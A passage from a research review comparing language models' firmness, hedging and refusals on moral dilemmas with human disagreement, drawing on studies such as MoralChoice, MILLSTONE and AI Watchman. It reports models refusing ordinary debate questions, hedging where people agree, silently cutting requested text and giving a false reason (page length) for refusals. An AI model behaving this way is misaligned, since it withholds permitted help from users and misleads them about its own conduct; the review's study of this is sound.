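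For 19 of the 22 models, the median of these probabilities was below one half. Newer releases from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to follow the rules more often than the same companies' older models. On the 108 scenarios Sauter and Schirmer used for the comparison, OpenAI's models broke the rule with an average probability of 0.29 and Anthropic's with 0.34, while Meta's and DeepSeek's averaged 0.47.

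An average near one half is hard to interpret. A model that gives the rule-breaking action a probability of 0.5 in ten scenarios has the same average as a model that is certain to break the rule in five and certain to follow it in the other five. Sauter and Schirmer separate these cases with *boundary mass*, the share of scenarios in which the model is close to an even split:

BM = (number of scenarios with |p − 0.5| ≤ δ) / (number of scenarios),

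where p is the probability of breaking the rule and δ sets how close counts as close. With δ at 0.2, the measure counts every scenario where p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The model that is always at 0.5 has a boundary mass of 1, and the model that is always certain has a boundary mass of 0.

On the 108 scenarios, with δ at the stricter value of 0.1, boundary mass was 0.06 for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and 0.16 for Meta's. The Meta models' average of 0.47 therefore came mostly from scenarios in which they leaned clearly one way or the other.

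Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people and treated the share who chose the rule-breaking action as the human counterpart of p. With δ at 0.2, boundary mass for people was 0.60, meaning 12 of the 20 scenarios divided them fairly evenly. For the GPT models and the two Claude 4.5 models, it was at most 0.2, or four scenarios.

Two features of the scoring make this contrast stronger than it appears. Each model's figure averages over six wordings, so a model that always picks the first option counts as undecided. Sauter and Schirmer also kept the 2023 survey's rule of scoring a wording with no valid answer as 0.5. Both choices can only push a confident model towards the boundary, but the GPT and Claude 4.5 models still scored far below people, who saw each scenario in one layout.

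The human data are less reliable. Each participant saw one of four versions of a scenario, so only about 33 people would have answered the original version of each. With so few answers, a scenario on which the public splits 70/30 could easily fall on either side of the cutoff. The participants were unpaid, 71% of them were under 35 and 86% had a European cultural background. They were told to go with their gut feeling, which may have produced more divided answers than careful thought would. The difference between 12 scenarios and four is probably too large for these problems to explain, but the exact figure of 0.60 deserves little weight.

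A model can have a high boundary mass and still match people's judgments poorly. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had scores between 0.5 and 0.65, much like people's. Sauter and Schirmer also sorted the 20 scenarios into three classes (rule-breaking preferred, rule-following preferred, ambiguous) and checked how often each model's class matched that of people. These two models matched on 30% and 35% of scenarios, about what random guessing would achieve. Llama 2 also gave far more refused or invalid replies than any other model, and some of its apparent uncertainty may come from scoring those replies as 0.5.

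Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, is another exception. Its boundary mass was 0.5, so it reflected more of the human spread than its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models matched people's class on 45% of scenarios, as did GPT-5.1. However, GPT-5.1's probability of breaking the rule differed from the human share by 0.41 on average, and only one of the other 21 models had a larger difference.

Sauter and Schirmer suggest that preference training makes commercial models decisive by penalising noncommittal answers. One comparison in their own data complicates this. Three of the open models started from the same pretrained Mistral model, and one of them, OpenHermes, had no preference training but was nearer to certainty across the scenarios than Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Decisiveness also varied with size among the open models. Average boundary mass (δ = 0.1) was 0.17 for those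 with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 0.065 for those with more than 100 billion.

Sauter and Schirmer ran the main tests with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the models may have looked decisive because they had no chance to deliberate. When they switched reasoning on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, the average probability of breaking the rule in the original scenarios changed by less than two percentage points. That suggests deliberation has little effect, although increases in some scenarios could have cancelled decreases in others.

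### Firm answers that reverse

Sauter and Schirmer's main experiment suggests that the models' decisiveness does not reflect settled moral views, because small additions to a scenario changed their answers. Each scenario had up to three variations, all with the same two available actions. In the hostage case, one variation adds that killing the gang leader could prevent further deaths and crimes. Another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with the reader's own family.

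Most of these additions raised the probability of breaking the rule by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that initially followed rules closely shifted about as much as those that did not. People shifted too, but the family version affected them most (12 points) and the explicit benefit least (8 points), whereas most models responded most strongly to the explicit benefit.

These averages don't show that some models reversed their choices completely. One scenario asks whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text mentioned the harm a ban would prevent, people's support for breaking the rule rose moderately, while some of the larger commercial models went from certainty on one side to certainty on the other. Mentioning sleepless nights and anxiety had the same effect on some GPT-4 and Claude models. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were rarely near the boundary on the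 original scenarios but often reversed their choice after an emotional detail or an explicit benefit was added.

This is some of the best evidence that models are too decisive. If a model were 55% sure of one action, a new consideration could reasonably lower that to 45%. A model that goes from certain of one action to certain of the opposite when one clause is added was probably overconfident at least once. The switch would be justified if the added clause settled the question, but the people in the survey did not think it did.

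The pattern was reversed for assisted death. People became more willing to help when the text described the patient's agony vividly, while most models' answers did not change. Sauter and Schirmer attribute this to rigid safety training. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

### When a model may decline to choose

Most of these tests require an answer, and anyone forced to choose between two options can look more decisive than they feel. Dickerson and colleagues addressed this problem in their study of choices between two patients who need the same kidney.

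In the first experiment, people and models had to choose one patient from each of 14 pairs. The patients differed in age, daily drinks and number of dependants. Each model answered the whole set 60 times at temperature 1. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the group's most common choice for a pair. Among the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

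This figure measures only the spread of answers, because each group's benchmark is its own most common choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku often favoured the patient with fewer dependants, which people generally did not, and that does not raise its score. A raised temperature did not restore the human spread either. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 12 of the 14 pairs even at temperature 2. (The temperature results have an oddity: on two pairs, several models were unanimous one way at temperature 1 and unanimous the other way at both 0 and 2. A change of temperature alone would be unlikely to do that, so some other detail of the runs may have differed.)

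Adding the coin flip made little difference to the models. People chose it at a similar rate across the pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, but far less than people did.

Models also rarely chose any of the four statements that replaced the coin flip, such as that both patients deserve the kidney, though the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to decide. Removing the record of earlier questions from the prompt also made a few models slightly more willing to use the coin. Without that record, Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped it every time for two pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank, and two other models did so for one such pair. Even these models were consistent in being undecided, and most people found those cases fairly easy.

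A further experiment suggests why models are so decisive. It compared every pair of eight patient profiles, which varied by age (young or old), drinking (light or heavy) and health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). The 289 human participants generally put age before drinking, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. A decision-maker who puts one attribute ahead of all others (a "lexical" priority) has no close calls unless the two patients tie on that attribute. Such a priority would produce the pattern Dickerson and colleagues found, but they did not test whether it explains the models' consistency.

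The most direct way to test whether models are too decisive is to give them cases known to divide people. Dickerson and colleagues used kidney allocation cases from an earlier study of how stable people's moral preferences are. When one patient was better on every attribute, typically more than 90% of people agreed, and the models agreed with them. In several of the contested cases, most models consistently favoured the patient that most people did not choose. Models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. A user who relied on the models in those contested cases would see neither the disagreement nor the more popular view.

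Dickerson and colleagues also cite earlier research that found models overconfident relative to people on variations of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who dies in an accident. This makes the result less likely to be specific to kidneys.

### Whether training on human decisions helps

If models are too decisive because they have not seen enough human hesitation, training on examples of it should help. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller open models on 3,960 kidney decisions by 132 people, then tested how well each model predicted ten further decisions by each person. When the coin flip was an option, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41–46% to 56–66%.

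Before this training, none of the four models chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60% of their coin flips fell on decisions where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person did. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the training increased indecision without teaching the models when it was appropriate.

Those error rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test scores models against individuals. Suppose a quarter of people flip the coin in each case, and nothing about the case predicts which people will. A model that also flipped the coin a quarter of the time would match the population's rate of indecision exactly. It would still miss 75% of the individual flips, and 75% of its own flips would be for people who had picked a patient. In the first coin-flip experiment, people's indecision was spread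 fairly evenly across the cases. Two simple statistical models that Dickerson and colleagues fitted to the same data reached only 64% and 67% accuracy, close to the best language model's. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from people being hard to predict.

### The reasons models give

A model could give the same verdict every time and still convey disagreement through its reasons, for example by citing loyalty in one run and honesty in another. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used a language model to extract the moral values from every human and model explanation. It grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values, and five people checked and revised the groups.

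Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models relied on their top ten much more heavily. Those ten made up 81.6% of all the values the models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The totals of 81.6% and 35.2% exaggerate the difference a reader would notice on any one dilemma. The human explanations come from a large crowd of commenters, while the model explanations come from a few systems told to be concise. Normalized entropy, which measures the variety of values within each dilemma (1 is the maximum), averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. Models therefore did give a narrower range of reasons, and the difference was wider on the dilemmas that divided people.

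Models can also give narrow reasons for verdicts that match people's. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 500 short items from ETHICS, an established set of moral test questions, and explain their labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of the items, but sometimes for different reasons. In one item, a driver's excuse for not paying a toll is that the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people said the theft was irrelevant to paying the toll, while every model called it morally wrong.

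The same difference appeared in the items about duties and excuses. People most often called an excuse irrelevant (38% of their choices), while the three leading models most often called it morally wrong (57%). People also cited the duty to keep promises more than any other principle on these items, while the models cited it much less often.

Machidon and colleagues measured how much the chosen rationales overlapped. Where annotators could select several principles, the overlap between two annotators is the number of principles both selected divided by the number either selected. If one person cites harm and another cites harm and disrespect, the overlap is 0.5.

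| Rationale | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and all models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind duties | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Grounds for claims of justice | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The principles people gave for everyday wrongs overlapped with models' principles only a little less than with other people's, so a model's reasons would not look very unusual beside another person's. The larger contrast is that the leading models gave much more similar reasons than people did, even though three companies built them. Someone who consults several chatbots for a range of perspectives may therefore get fewer perspectives than the number of chatbots suggests.

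This study is less informative about whether models' verdicts are too firm. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 88% of the time, so most items were not very contested. All five annotators had broadly Central European backgrounds, and Machidon and colleagues caution that a stated rationale does not show how a model reached its verdict.

The newest model in these four studies is ChatGPT 5.2, so the result may not hold for later models. Different companies' models differed widely on the cognitive tasks in *CogGym*, which suggests that recent models don't inevitably give narrow answers, although those tasks were not moral dilemmas.

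All four studies also asked for a verdict in a fixed format, such as a letter, a label or the name of a patient, whereas people who bring a moral problem to a chatbot usually get several paragraphs. The Moral Dilemma Dataset paper notes that its method assumes someone asks the same question many times, but users often see only one reply. It suggests that a single reply could set out several moral perspectives, so that users would learn about the disagreement without asking again.

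## The case that hedging reflects training and not the question

When someone asks a chatbot whether to help a dying parent end her life, the reply often runs to several paragraphs and gives no verdict. This may mostly reflect how the developer trained the model, rather than how hard the question is. On this view, models respond to subjects such as abortion, guns and suicide with careful language or a refusal whatever the particular question is, and it matters little whether people disagree about it.

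Training could easily make a model hedge regardless of how much people disagree. A developer that wants its model to stay out of abortion politics can have raters mark down every reply that takes a side on abortion. The model then learns to hedge on the subject, although nothing in the procedure measures how many people disagree.

The view that hedging comes from training is hard to test because developers are most cautious about the subjects people fight over. A model that had learned only a list of touchy subjects would still hedge more on assisted dying than on pedestrian crossings, and would seem to follow human disagreement. The most informative questions are those where sensitivity doesn't match disagreement. If the view is right, models should hedge on sensitive questions even where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a husband may forbid his wife to see her friends. They should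 be firm about everyday quarrels that split people evenly. Models from different developers should also treat the same question differently.

The Moral Dilemma Dataset supports the prediction about everyday quarrels, since OpenAI's models often settled on one verdict where commenters were almost evenly split. Research on refusals and on advice provides evidence for the other two predictions.

### The questions Claude Opus 4 declined

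ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, sets out arguments on both sides of 107 debates in American life, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) used these debates in *MILLSTONE* to test how far arguments move a model's stance. They had a model rewrite each question in neutral terms and put it in six wordings, all of which demanded a choice. Two included the sentence "No neutral responses allowed." Each tested model answered each wording 15 times without arguments, for 90 answers per issue, and then answered again with arguments for one side or both.

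Five models took the whole test: Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Only Claude Opus 4 often declined to choose. With no arguments supplied, it refused more than 30% of the time on 19 issues, including gun control (83.3%), American socialism (76.7%), reparations for slavery (74.4%), sanctuary cities (68.9%) and legal abortion (37.8%). The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. The two Claude models have the same developer, so company policy alone can't explain the difference unless the policy changed between models. Triedman and Shmatikov suggest that Anthropic deliberately trained Opus 4 not to answer questions about its political views.

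The comparison is weaker for the other four models in the study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini. To save money, Triedman and Shmatikov tested them on only ten issues. They chose issues on which the first five models disagreed and left out any on which refusal was Opus 4's most common response. The four models' low refusal rates therefore don't show how they would have responded on gun control.

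Opus 4 answered some contested questions. All five models that took the whole test supported medical aid in dying almost every time. On average, 98.9% of their answers were in favour and 0.7% against, so Opus 4 refused at most two of the 90 times it was asked. The models supported voting rights for people with felony convictions almost as uniformly. They mostly opposed the death penalty and hardly ever refused to answer, although Americans are far from unanimous on it. If refusals followed disagreement, Opus 4 should have declined some of these questions too. A list of subjects that Anthropic regarded as politically risky would explain the pattern better. But Triedman and Shmatikov did not survey the public, and the refused issues may divide Americans more evenly than the others.

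The refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even when both sides had equally many. Balanced arguments don't settle a dispute about reparations or make the public less divided, but they make the request look less like a demand for the model's own political views and more like a request to weigh documents. This is consistent with the model having been trained to avoid a certain kind of request.

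Opus 4's refusals also made it look opposed to positions it usually took when it did answer. It differed from Claude 3.5 Haiku mainly in whether it answered at all. On gun control, Haiku took the "pro" side in 98.9% of its responses and Opus 4 in 14.4%, which makes gun control one of the issues on which models disagreed most. But Opus 4's percentages work out to 75 refusals, 13 answers in favour and 2 against out of 90 responses, so it took the "pro" side in 13 of the 15 answers it gave. On reparations, the counts are 67 refusals, 16 answers in favour and 7 against.

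### Hedging where a forum agrees

Refusals are easy to count but uncommon. Most guarded replies give some advice but phrase it cautiously. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) studied this caution using 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for advice about trouble with a partner. Four low-cost models (DeepSeek v3.2, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Mistral's Ministral 8B) replied to every post, with no instructions beyond its text. Van Nuenen compared their replies with each post's highest-voted substantial comment by counting phrases from prepared lists, such as phrases that urge leaving or staying.

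In one case, a woman's partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top comment began "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model asked whether she had tried an open conversation about how his behaviour made her feel.

This difference held across the whole sample. The *leave ratio*, which measures how far a reply's wording favours leaving, was 0.58 for the top comments and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models. The comments also used confident wording more often. Models used warning terms such as "red flags" about as often as commenters did, but seldom recommended acting on these warnings.

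The 153 posts on which at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving are the informative ones for the view that hedging reflects training. Many of them described controlling behaviour or infidelity.

| | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, posts where commenters agreed on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top human comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
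| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The gap between people and models was widest where forum users agreed most, and it kept widening as van Nuenen raised the required level of agreement. If the models' hedging tracked human disagreement, the gap should have narrowed.

Some of that widening comes from choosing posts whose commenters used a lot of exit language. This selection raises the human figure, and even a second group of commenters would probably score somewhat lower. The models did respond to the situation, since all four favoured leaving more on these posts than on the rest. Their average ratio was about half the human ratio in both columns. That looks like a proportional reduction in firm advice, whereas a model that ignored the question would have the same ratio in both columns.

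A separate comparison suffers less from the selection problem. Van Nuenen also had the models sort the posts into 70 kinds of relationship problem, and on 891 posts all four picked a category that involves harm. The models' leave ratio on these posts was only 0.39, against 0.64 for the comments and 0.28 for the models' replies to posts where none of them saw harm. The models also used nine times as much hedging language as the commenters. They appeared to have no doubt that these situations were harmful, so such doubt can't account for much of the difference.

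When van Nuenen told the models to respond to 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in hedging fell by 48% and the gap in advice to leave fell by 38%. DeepSeek's replies became blunt, while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. Much of the caution is therefore a default style, since the instruction reduced it while the posts stayed the same.

This is limited evidence of human agreement, because voting on the forum rewards blunt comments and commenters hear only one side of each story. A counsellor who had met neither partner might reasonably hedge where commenters say "run". Van Nuenen treats the forum as a baseline for comparison, not a standard of good advice, and adds that the design can't show whether safety training, the training text or the models' architecture produced the caution. The models used therapeutic phrases such as "boundaries" and "healing" at a fairly even rate across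 topics, including splitting rent, while commenters' use of them varied a great deal. This points more to a general style than to caution about particular sensitive subjects, though either would make a hedge a poor guide to disagreement.

### Refusals that vary by developer and date

If refusals come from company policy, they should differ between companies and change when policy does. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman to look for both (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. They ran the whole set in English and Chinese about every two weeks between July and September 2025.

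Refusal rates were low overall (1.2% for GPT-5, 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and about 2.5% for DeepSeek), but the models differed much more on topics that are sensitive in China, such as censorship and the persecution of Uyghurs. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of those pages, GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% and GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Every model got the same pages, so the difference has to come from the developers or the laws they work under. Dai and colleagues point out that Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

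American developers also set rules for contested subjects. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that its moderation policies would give priority to "intellectual freedom". It also promised fewer outright refusals in its published description of GPT-5. In the monitoring, GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. However, Dai and colleagues also found that models, especially newer ones such as GPT-5, sometimes replaced or cut parts of the text without disclosing it. A falling refusal rate can therefore overstate how much more open a model has become.

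Some changes were unannounced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication at the time, but can only speculate about a connection.

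These are small numbers of pages, and the 20% for GPT-5 was only two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". To check whether the rise was chance, Dai and colleagues ran several pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused a control page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though that page had passed in earlier rounds. American opinion about abortion can't have shifted much in a fortnight, so a change in public disagreement is not a plausible cause of the rise.

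Repeating an encyclopaedia article is very different from making a moral judgment, and a model could refuse one and comply with the other. Many refusals also had no obvious link to the subject, and about 70% of GPT-4.1's cited the length of the page. The monitoring shows that a developer's choices can make a model more or less willing to discuss one subject within weeks, but it doesn't show how the same models answer moral dilemmas.

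### How a refusal becomes a number for uncertainty

Researchers' scoring can make refusals look like moral uncertainty. In MoralChoice, Scherrer and colleagues scored a wording as an even split if the model gave no valid answer to it, and Sauter and Schirmer kept this rule.

Suppose a model refuses a dilemma under three of the six wordings and always picks the same action under the other three. Its marginal action likelihood is

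(3 × 0.5 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 0.75,

and the entropy of a 75/25 split is 0.81 bits. Anyone who saw only that figure would conclude that the model was fairly torn. In fact it never once chose the other action.

The same calculation for other numbers of refused wordings gives this table, again for an invented model that always picks one action when it answers:

| Wordings refused (of 6) | Action likelihood | Marginal entropy (bits) | QF-E (bits) | QF-C |
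|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that refuses all six wordings gets the same QF-E and QF-C scores as a model that is torn under every wording, because "no answer" is scored as 0.5, the same as a real even split. Being torn under every wording is the pattern that best supports the claim that models are unsure where questions are hard. If any likelihood within 0.2 of an even split counts as close, the invented model would also add to Sauter and Schirmer's boundary mass once it refused four or more wordings.

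The rule can also err in the opposite direction, because it applies only when every answer to a wording is invalid. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and answers once, the nine refusals drop out and the single answer gives a likelihood of 1 or 0, which indicates complete certainty. If the model refused the tenth time too, the rule would treat it as completely uncertain on that wording.

Opus 4's answers on gun control show how much the choice of rule can matter. Its 75 refusals are exactly the number that would fill five of the six wordings. If they fell that way, the MoralChoice rule would give a likelihood of 0.56 and an entropy of 0.99 bits. Scoring only the 15 answers it gave would produce an entropy of 0.57 bits. (The published percentages don't show how the refusals were spread over the wordings, and scoring only the answers would ignore the most noticeable thing the model did.)

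Refusals probably add little to the measured uncertainty of most models in the MoralChoice studies. Scherrer and colleagues got answers by telling models not to refuse, and Sauter and Schirmer report that refused and invalid answers together stayed below 5% for most models. The table gives a rough ceiling on what 5% could do. Each refusal adds the most entropy when it is the only one in its scenario. If 5% of all wordings were refused, one per affected scenario, 30% of the scenarios would each gain 0.41 bits, and an otherwise certain model would average about 0.12 bits. That is well short of the 0.7 bits that the firmer models averaged in 2023. Refusals therefore can't explain most of the uncertainty in these surveys, although they could matter a great deal for one model or on one subject.

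The instruction not to refuse removes behaviour that a user would see when asking the same question without it, so a survey can show a clear preference on a subject that the model would normally decline to discuss.

### Firmer choices and more guarded prose

Preference training can make models firm in one-letter answers and cautious in essays, because raters can want different things from each. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that this training makes models firm on ambiguous dilemmas, where the seven firmest models split their answers about 80/20. The view that hedging is learned holds that the same training makes models cautious.

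The mathematics of preference training makes this easier to see. In its standard form, the developer rewards replies that score well and penalises the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of a reply y, r(y) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

For any two replies, training multiplies the starting odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by e^(gap/β), where gap is the difference between their scores. Real training only approximates this, but it clearly shifts the odds toward the higher-scoring reply.

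Suppose a hypothetical model splits 60/40 between "refuse" and "assist" when it must answer in one word, and raters slightly prefer "refuse", by a gap of 2β. Training multiplies the odds of "refuse" by e² ≈ 7.39, from 1.5 to 11.1, so the split becomes 92/8 and entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.41 bits. Suppose the same model, when answering at length, starts out giving a verdict in 70% of its replies and a survey of both sides in 30%. If raters prefer the survey by the same gap, its share rises to 76%. Training has made the model firmer in one-word answers and more guarded in long ones, although the dilemma is no harder or easier and the same number of people disagree about it.

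Demonstrating this in a real model would require putting the same dilemmas to a base model and its trained version, and recording both one-word answers and free prose. Existing comparisons do only part of this. In Jang and colleagues' figures for OLMo-2, trained models settle on single answers, but the questions have no moral content. Sauter and Schirmer tested three models built on one Mistral base, but only one, Zephyr, had preference training, and they did not test the base model itself. Triedman and Shmatikov describe a 2024 study of political opinions by David Rozado, in which base models were relatively unbiased and fine-tuned models leaned left. This suggests that training changes a model's positions, but it doesn't show whether training makes the model hedge more.

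Röttger and colleagues (2024), whose work Triedman and Shmatikov summarise, found that models' political answers depended heavily on whether the question forced a multiple choice or allowed an open response. A forced answer is therefore an unreliable guide to what a model writes when it can qualify its answer.

There is also some direct evidence that how much a model hedges can fail to match how much its sampled answers vary. In the sneeze example in the opening section, the answers were correct and unanimous but contained phrases such as "I think". On gun control, Opus 4 refused in five-sixths of its answers but leaned heavily one way in the rest. In the relationship study, van Nuenen reran 500 posts at temperature 0.2 instead of 0.7, and the measures of style changed by only 0.02 on average. Lowering the temperature removes much of the variation between a model's runs, so the hedging must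 have been part of the model's most likely reply.

These cases show that researchers can't use hedging as a stand-in for sampled uncertainty, or the reverse. They don't establish that the two are unrelated in general. Across a large set of dilemmas, hedging could still be somewhat more common where verdicts vary.

Opus 4 does not fit the simplest version of this account, in which training makes models answer firmly when forced to choose. It was instructed to pick one side in a fixed format and still refused. Indecision in the kidney allocation study also varied with the model and the prompt. Preference training can presumably teach a model to decline in any format, depending on what the developer rewards.

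### When declining is the right answer

A defender of hedging can reply that some questions have no determinate answer, so a model that declines to choose has made no mistake. Venugopal (2026) makes this argument formally, without experiments, in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*. The title refers to a theorem about databases spread over several computers, which must either refuse some requests or risk giving out-of-date answers when the connection between the computers fails.

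Venugopal calls a question underdetermined if the facts it supplies are compatible with more than one answer. One example is a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and student B has 8.7 and severe need. Who should receive it? A rule that combines the two considerations could be

V(i) = α × merit(i) + (1 − α) × need(i),

where α is the weight on merit. If merit is the grade average divided by 10, moderate need counts as 0.5 and severe need as 1, student A comes out ahead only when α is above about 0.86. The question doesn't give α, so the facts don't settle who should win.

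The conjecture is that no reply to such a question can follow strictly from the facts given, favour neither option without a stated reason, and also name a winner. Naming student B requires assuming that need matters a good deal, which nobody has stated. Declining to choose avoids that assumption but helps the user less. The facts don't support calling the two students equally deserving either. Venugopal recommends stating the criterion: if the scholarship rewards merit, choose A, and if it rewards need, choose B. Many replies that researchers would count as hedging have this form, and they may be the best available.

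If the argument relies only on the facts in the question, it also justifies hedging where nobody wants a model to hedge. "A pedestrian is crossing and you can slow down or accelerate" doesn't entail that you should slow down without the premise that killing people is wrong. So the model has to bring some moral premises of its own, and the argument needs a way to tell which ones it may bring. The obvious answer is the ones that almost everyone accepts. Human agreement then determines when declining is correct, and a model that declines correctly should hedge more on questions that divide people.

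Justified restraint and trained caution should therefore produce different behavior, which experiments could detect. The most direct experiment is to supply the missing criterion. If a model declines to choose between the students but picks B once told that the fund is for students who could not otherwise attend, it had good reason to decline at first, because it lacked a relevant premise. A model that still declines after the user has settled every relevant value is probably reacting to the subject. Researchers could also place the same conflict in different settings, such as a broken promise in a dispute over abortion and in a dispute over a garden fence. Restraint that comes from the structure of the question should appear in both.

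The evidence on these tests is limited and mostly favours trained caution. Opus 4 stopped refusing when Triedman and Shmatikov added balanced arguments about reparations. Those arguments supply considerations but not how much each should count, so by Venugopal's standard they leave the question as open as before. In the relationship posts, the models hedged even where all of them had classed the situation as harmful. A defender of the hedging could answer that a single account of a relationship always leaves out facts that matter, and the study can't rule that out.

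Models' stated reasons for declining are poor evidence either way. GPT-4.1 said it didn't repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs because of its length, but Dai and colleagues counted more than 380 cases in their data where it had repeated a longer page.

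## Whether the scenario sets measure real human disagreement

Published tests of models' moral uncertainty measure the models far more thoroughly than they measure human disagreement. For each ambiguous scenario, the MoralChoice survey collected 60 answers from every model but no human verdicts.

### How MoralChoice sorted its scenarios

People did check the clear half of the scenarios. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios, and Scherrer and colleagues removed the duplicates and the incoherent ones. For each remaining scenario, three annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, judged whether one action was clearly preferable to the other. The researchers dropped any scenario that the majority found ambiguous, which left 687. All three annotators agreed on 90% of these judgments.

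This is reasonable evidence that the clear scenarios are clear. If a share p of people would say that one action is clearly better, the chance that three randomly chosen people all agree is

p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p).

For this to equal 0.90, p must be about 0.97. The check is weaker for any single scenario. If only 80% of people find a scenario clear, a majority of three annotators would still rate it clear 90% of the time, and if half of people do, a majority would rate it clear half the time. The annotators also judged how clear the choice was, which differs from how many people would make it, since someone can find an answer obvious and still be in the minority.

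The ambiguous half had no such check. Scherrer and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios by hand, ten for each moral rule, and confirmed among themselves that these were ambiguous. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 then generated 2,000 more from these examples, and the researchers discarded those that were repetitive, incoherent or, in their own view, not ambiguous. For the final 680, they asked Surge AI's annotators only which moral rules each action broke, not which action they would choose.

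The instructions to text-davinci-003 are another reason for doubt. The model was told to write a story in which one action keeps a rule and the other breaks it, with a detail that makes breaking the rule "more attractive". In one scenario, a friend who has written several successful papers for other students offers to write your final paper for a price. His record makes cheating more tempting without giving any moral reason for it. In another, your employer is illegally using banned pesticides, and you can expose this or keep quiet. The survey question is "Which of the following would you do?" People might honestly split on that, but they would probably not split evenly on which action is right.

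Sauter and Schirmer counted the annotators' labels for all 680 scenarios:

| Which action breaks a moral rule, according to the annotators | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Only the second | 535 |
| Neither | 65 |
| Both | 29 |
| Only the first | 9 |
| No agreement on at least one action | 42 |

Scherrer and colleagues describe each ambiguous scenario as a choice between two potentially unfavourable actions, but annotators found that both actions broke a rule in only 4% of them. The other scenarios can still be hard. People disagree about whether to help a dying mother end her life, for example, even though helping her breaks an obvious rule and refusing does not. But a model could answer most of the set simply by following the rules, so firm answers there may reflect rule-following and be little evidence of how the model handles a real conflict of duties.

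The best human evidence on the ambiguous half is Sauter and Schirmer's survey of 20 scenarios, each with exactly one rule-breaking action. People divided fairly evenly on 12 of them, but more than 70% chose the same action in each of the other eight. If the 20 scenarios are typical, about 40% of the ambiguous half is not very contested, although with so few the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Chance is unlikely to explain all eight majorities, because if people were evenly split on a scenario, a sample of 33 would produce a majority above 70% only about 1% of the time. A model's firm preference for the majority's choice in those eight scenarios does not mask a deep human disagreement.

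### How many answers a dilemma needs

A sample's split differs from the population's by chance. The usual size of this difference is the standard error,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of the population giving one answer and n is the number of people asked. The error is largest when people are evenly split.

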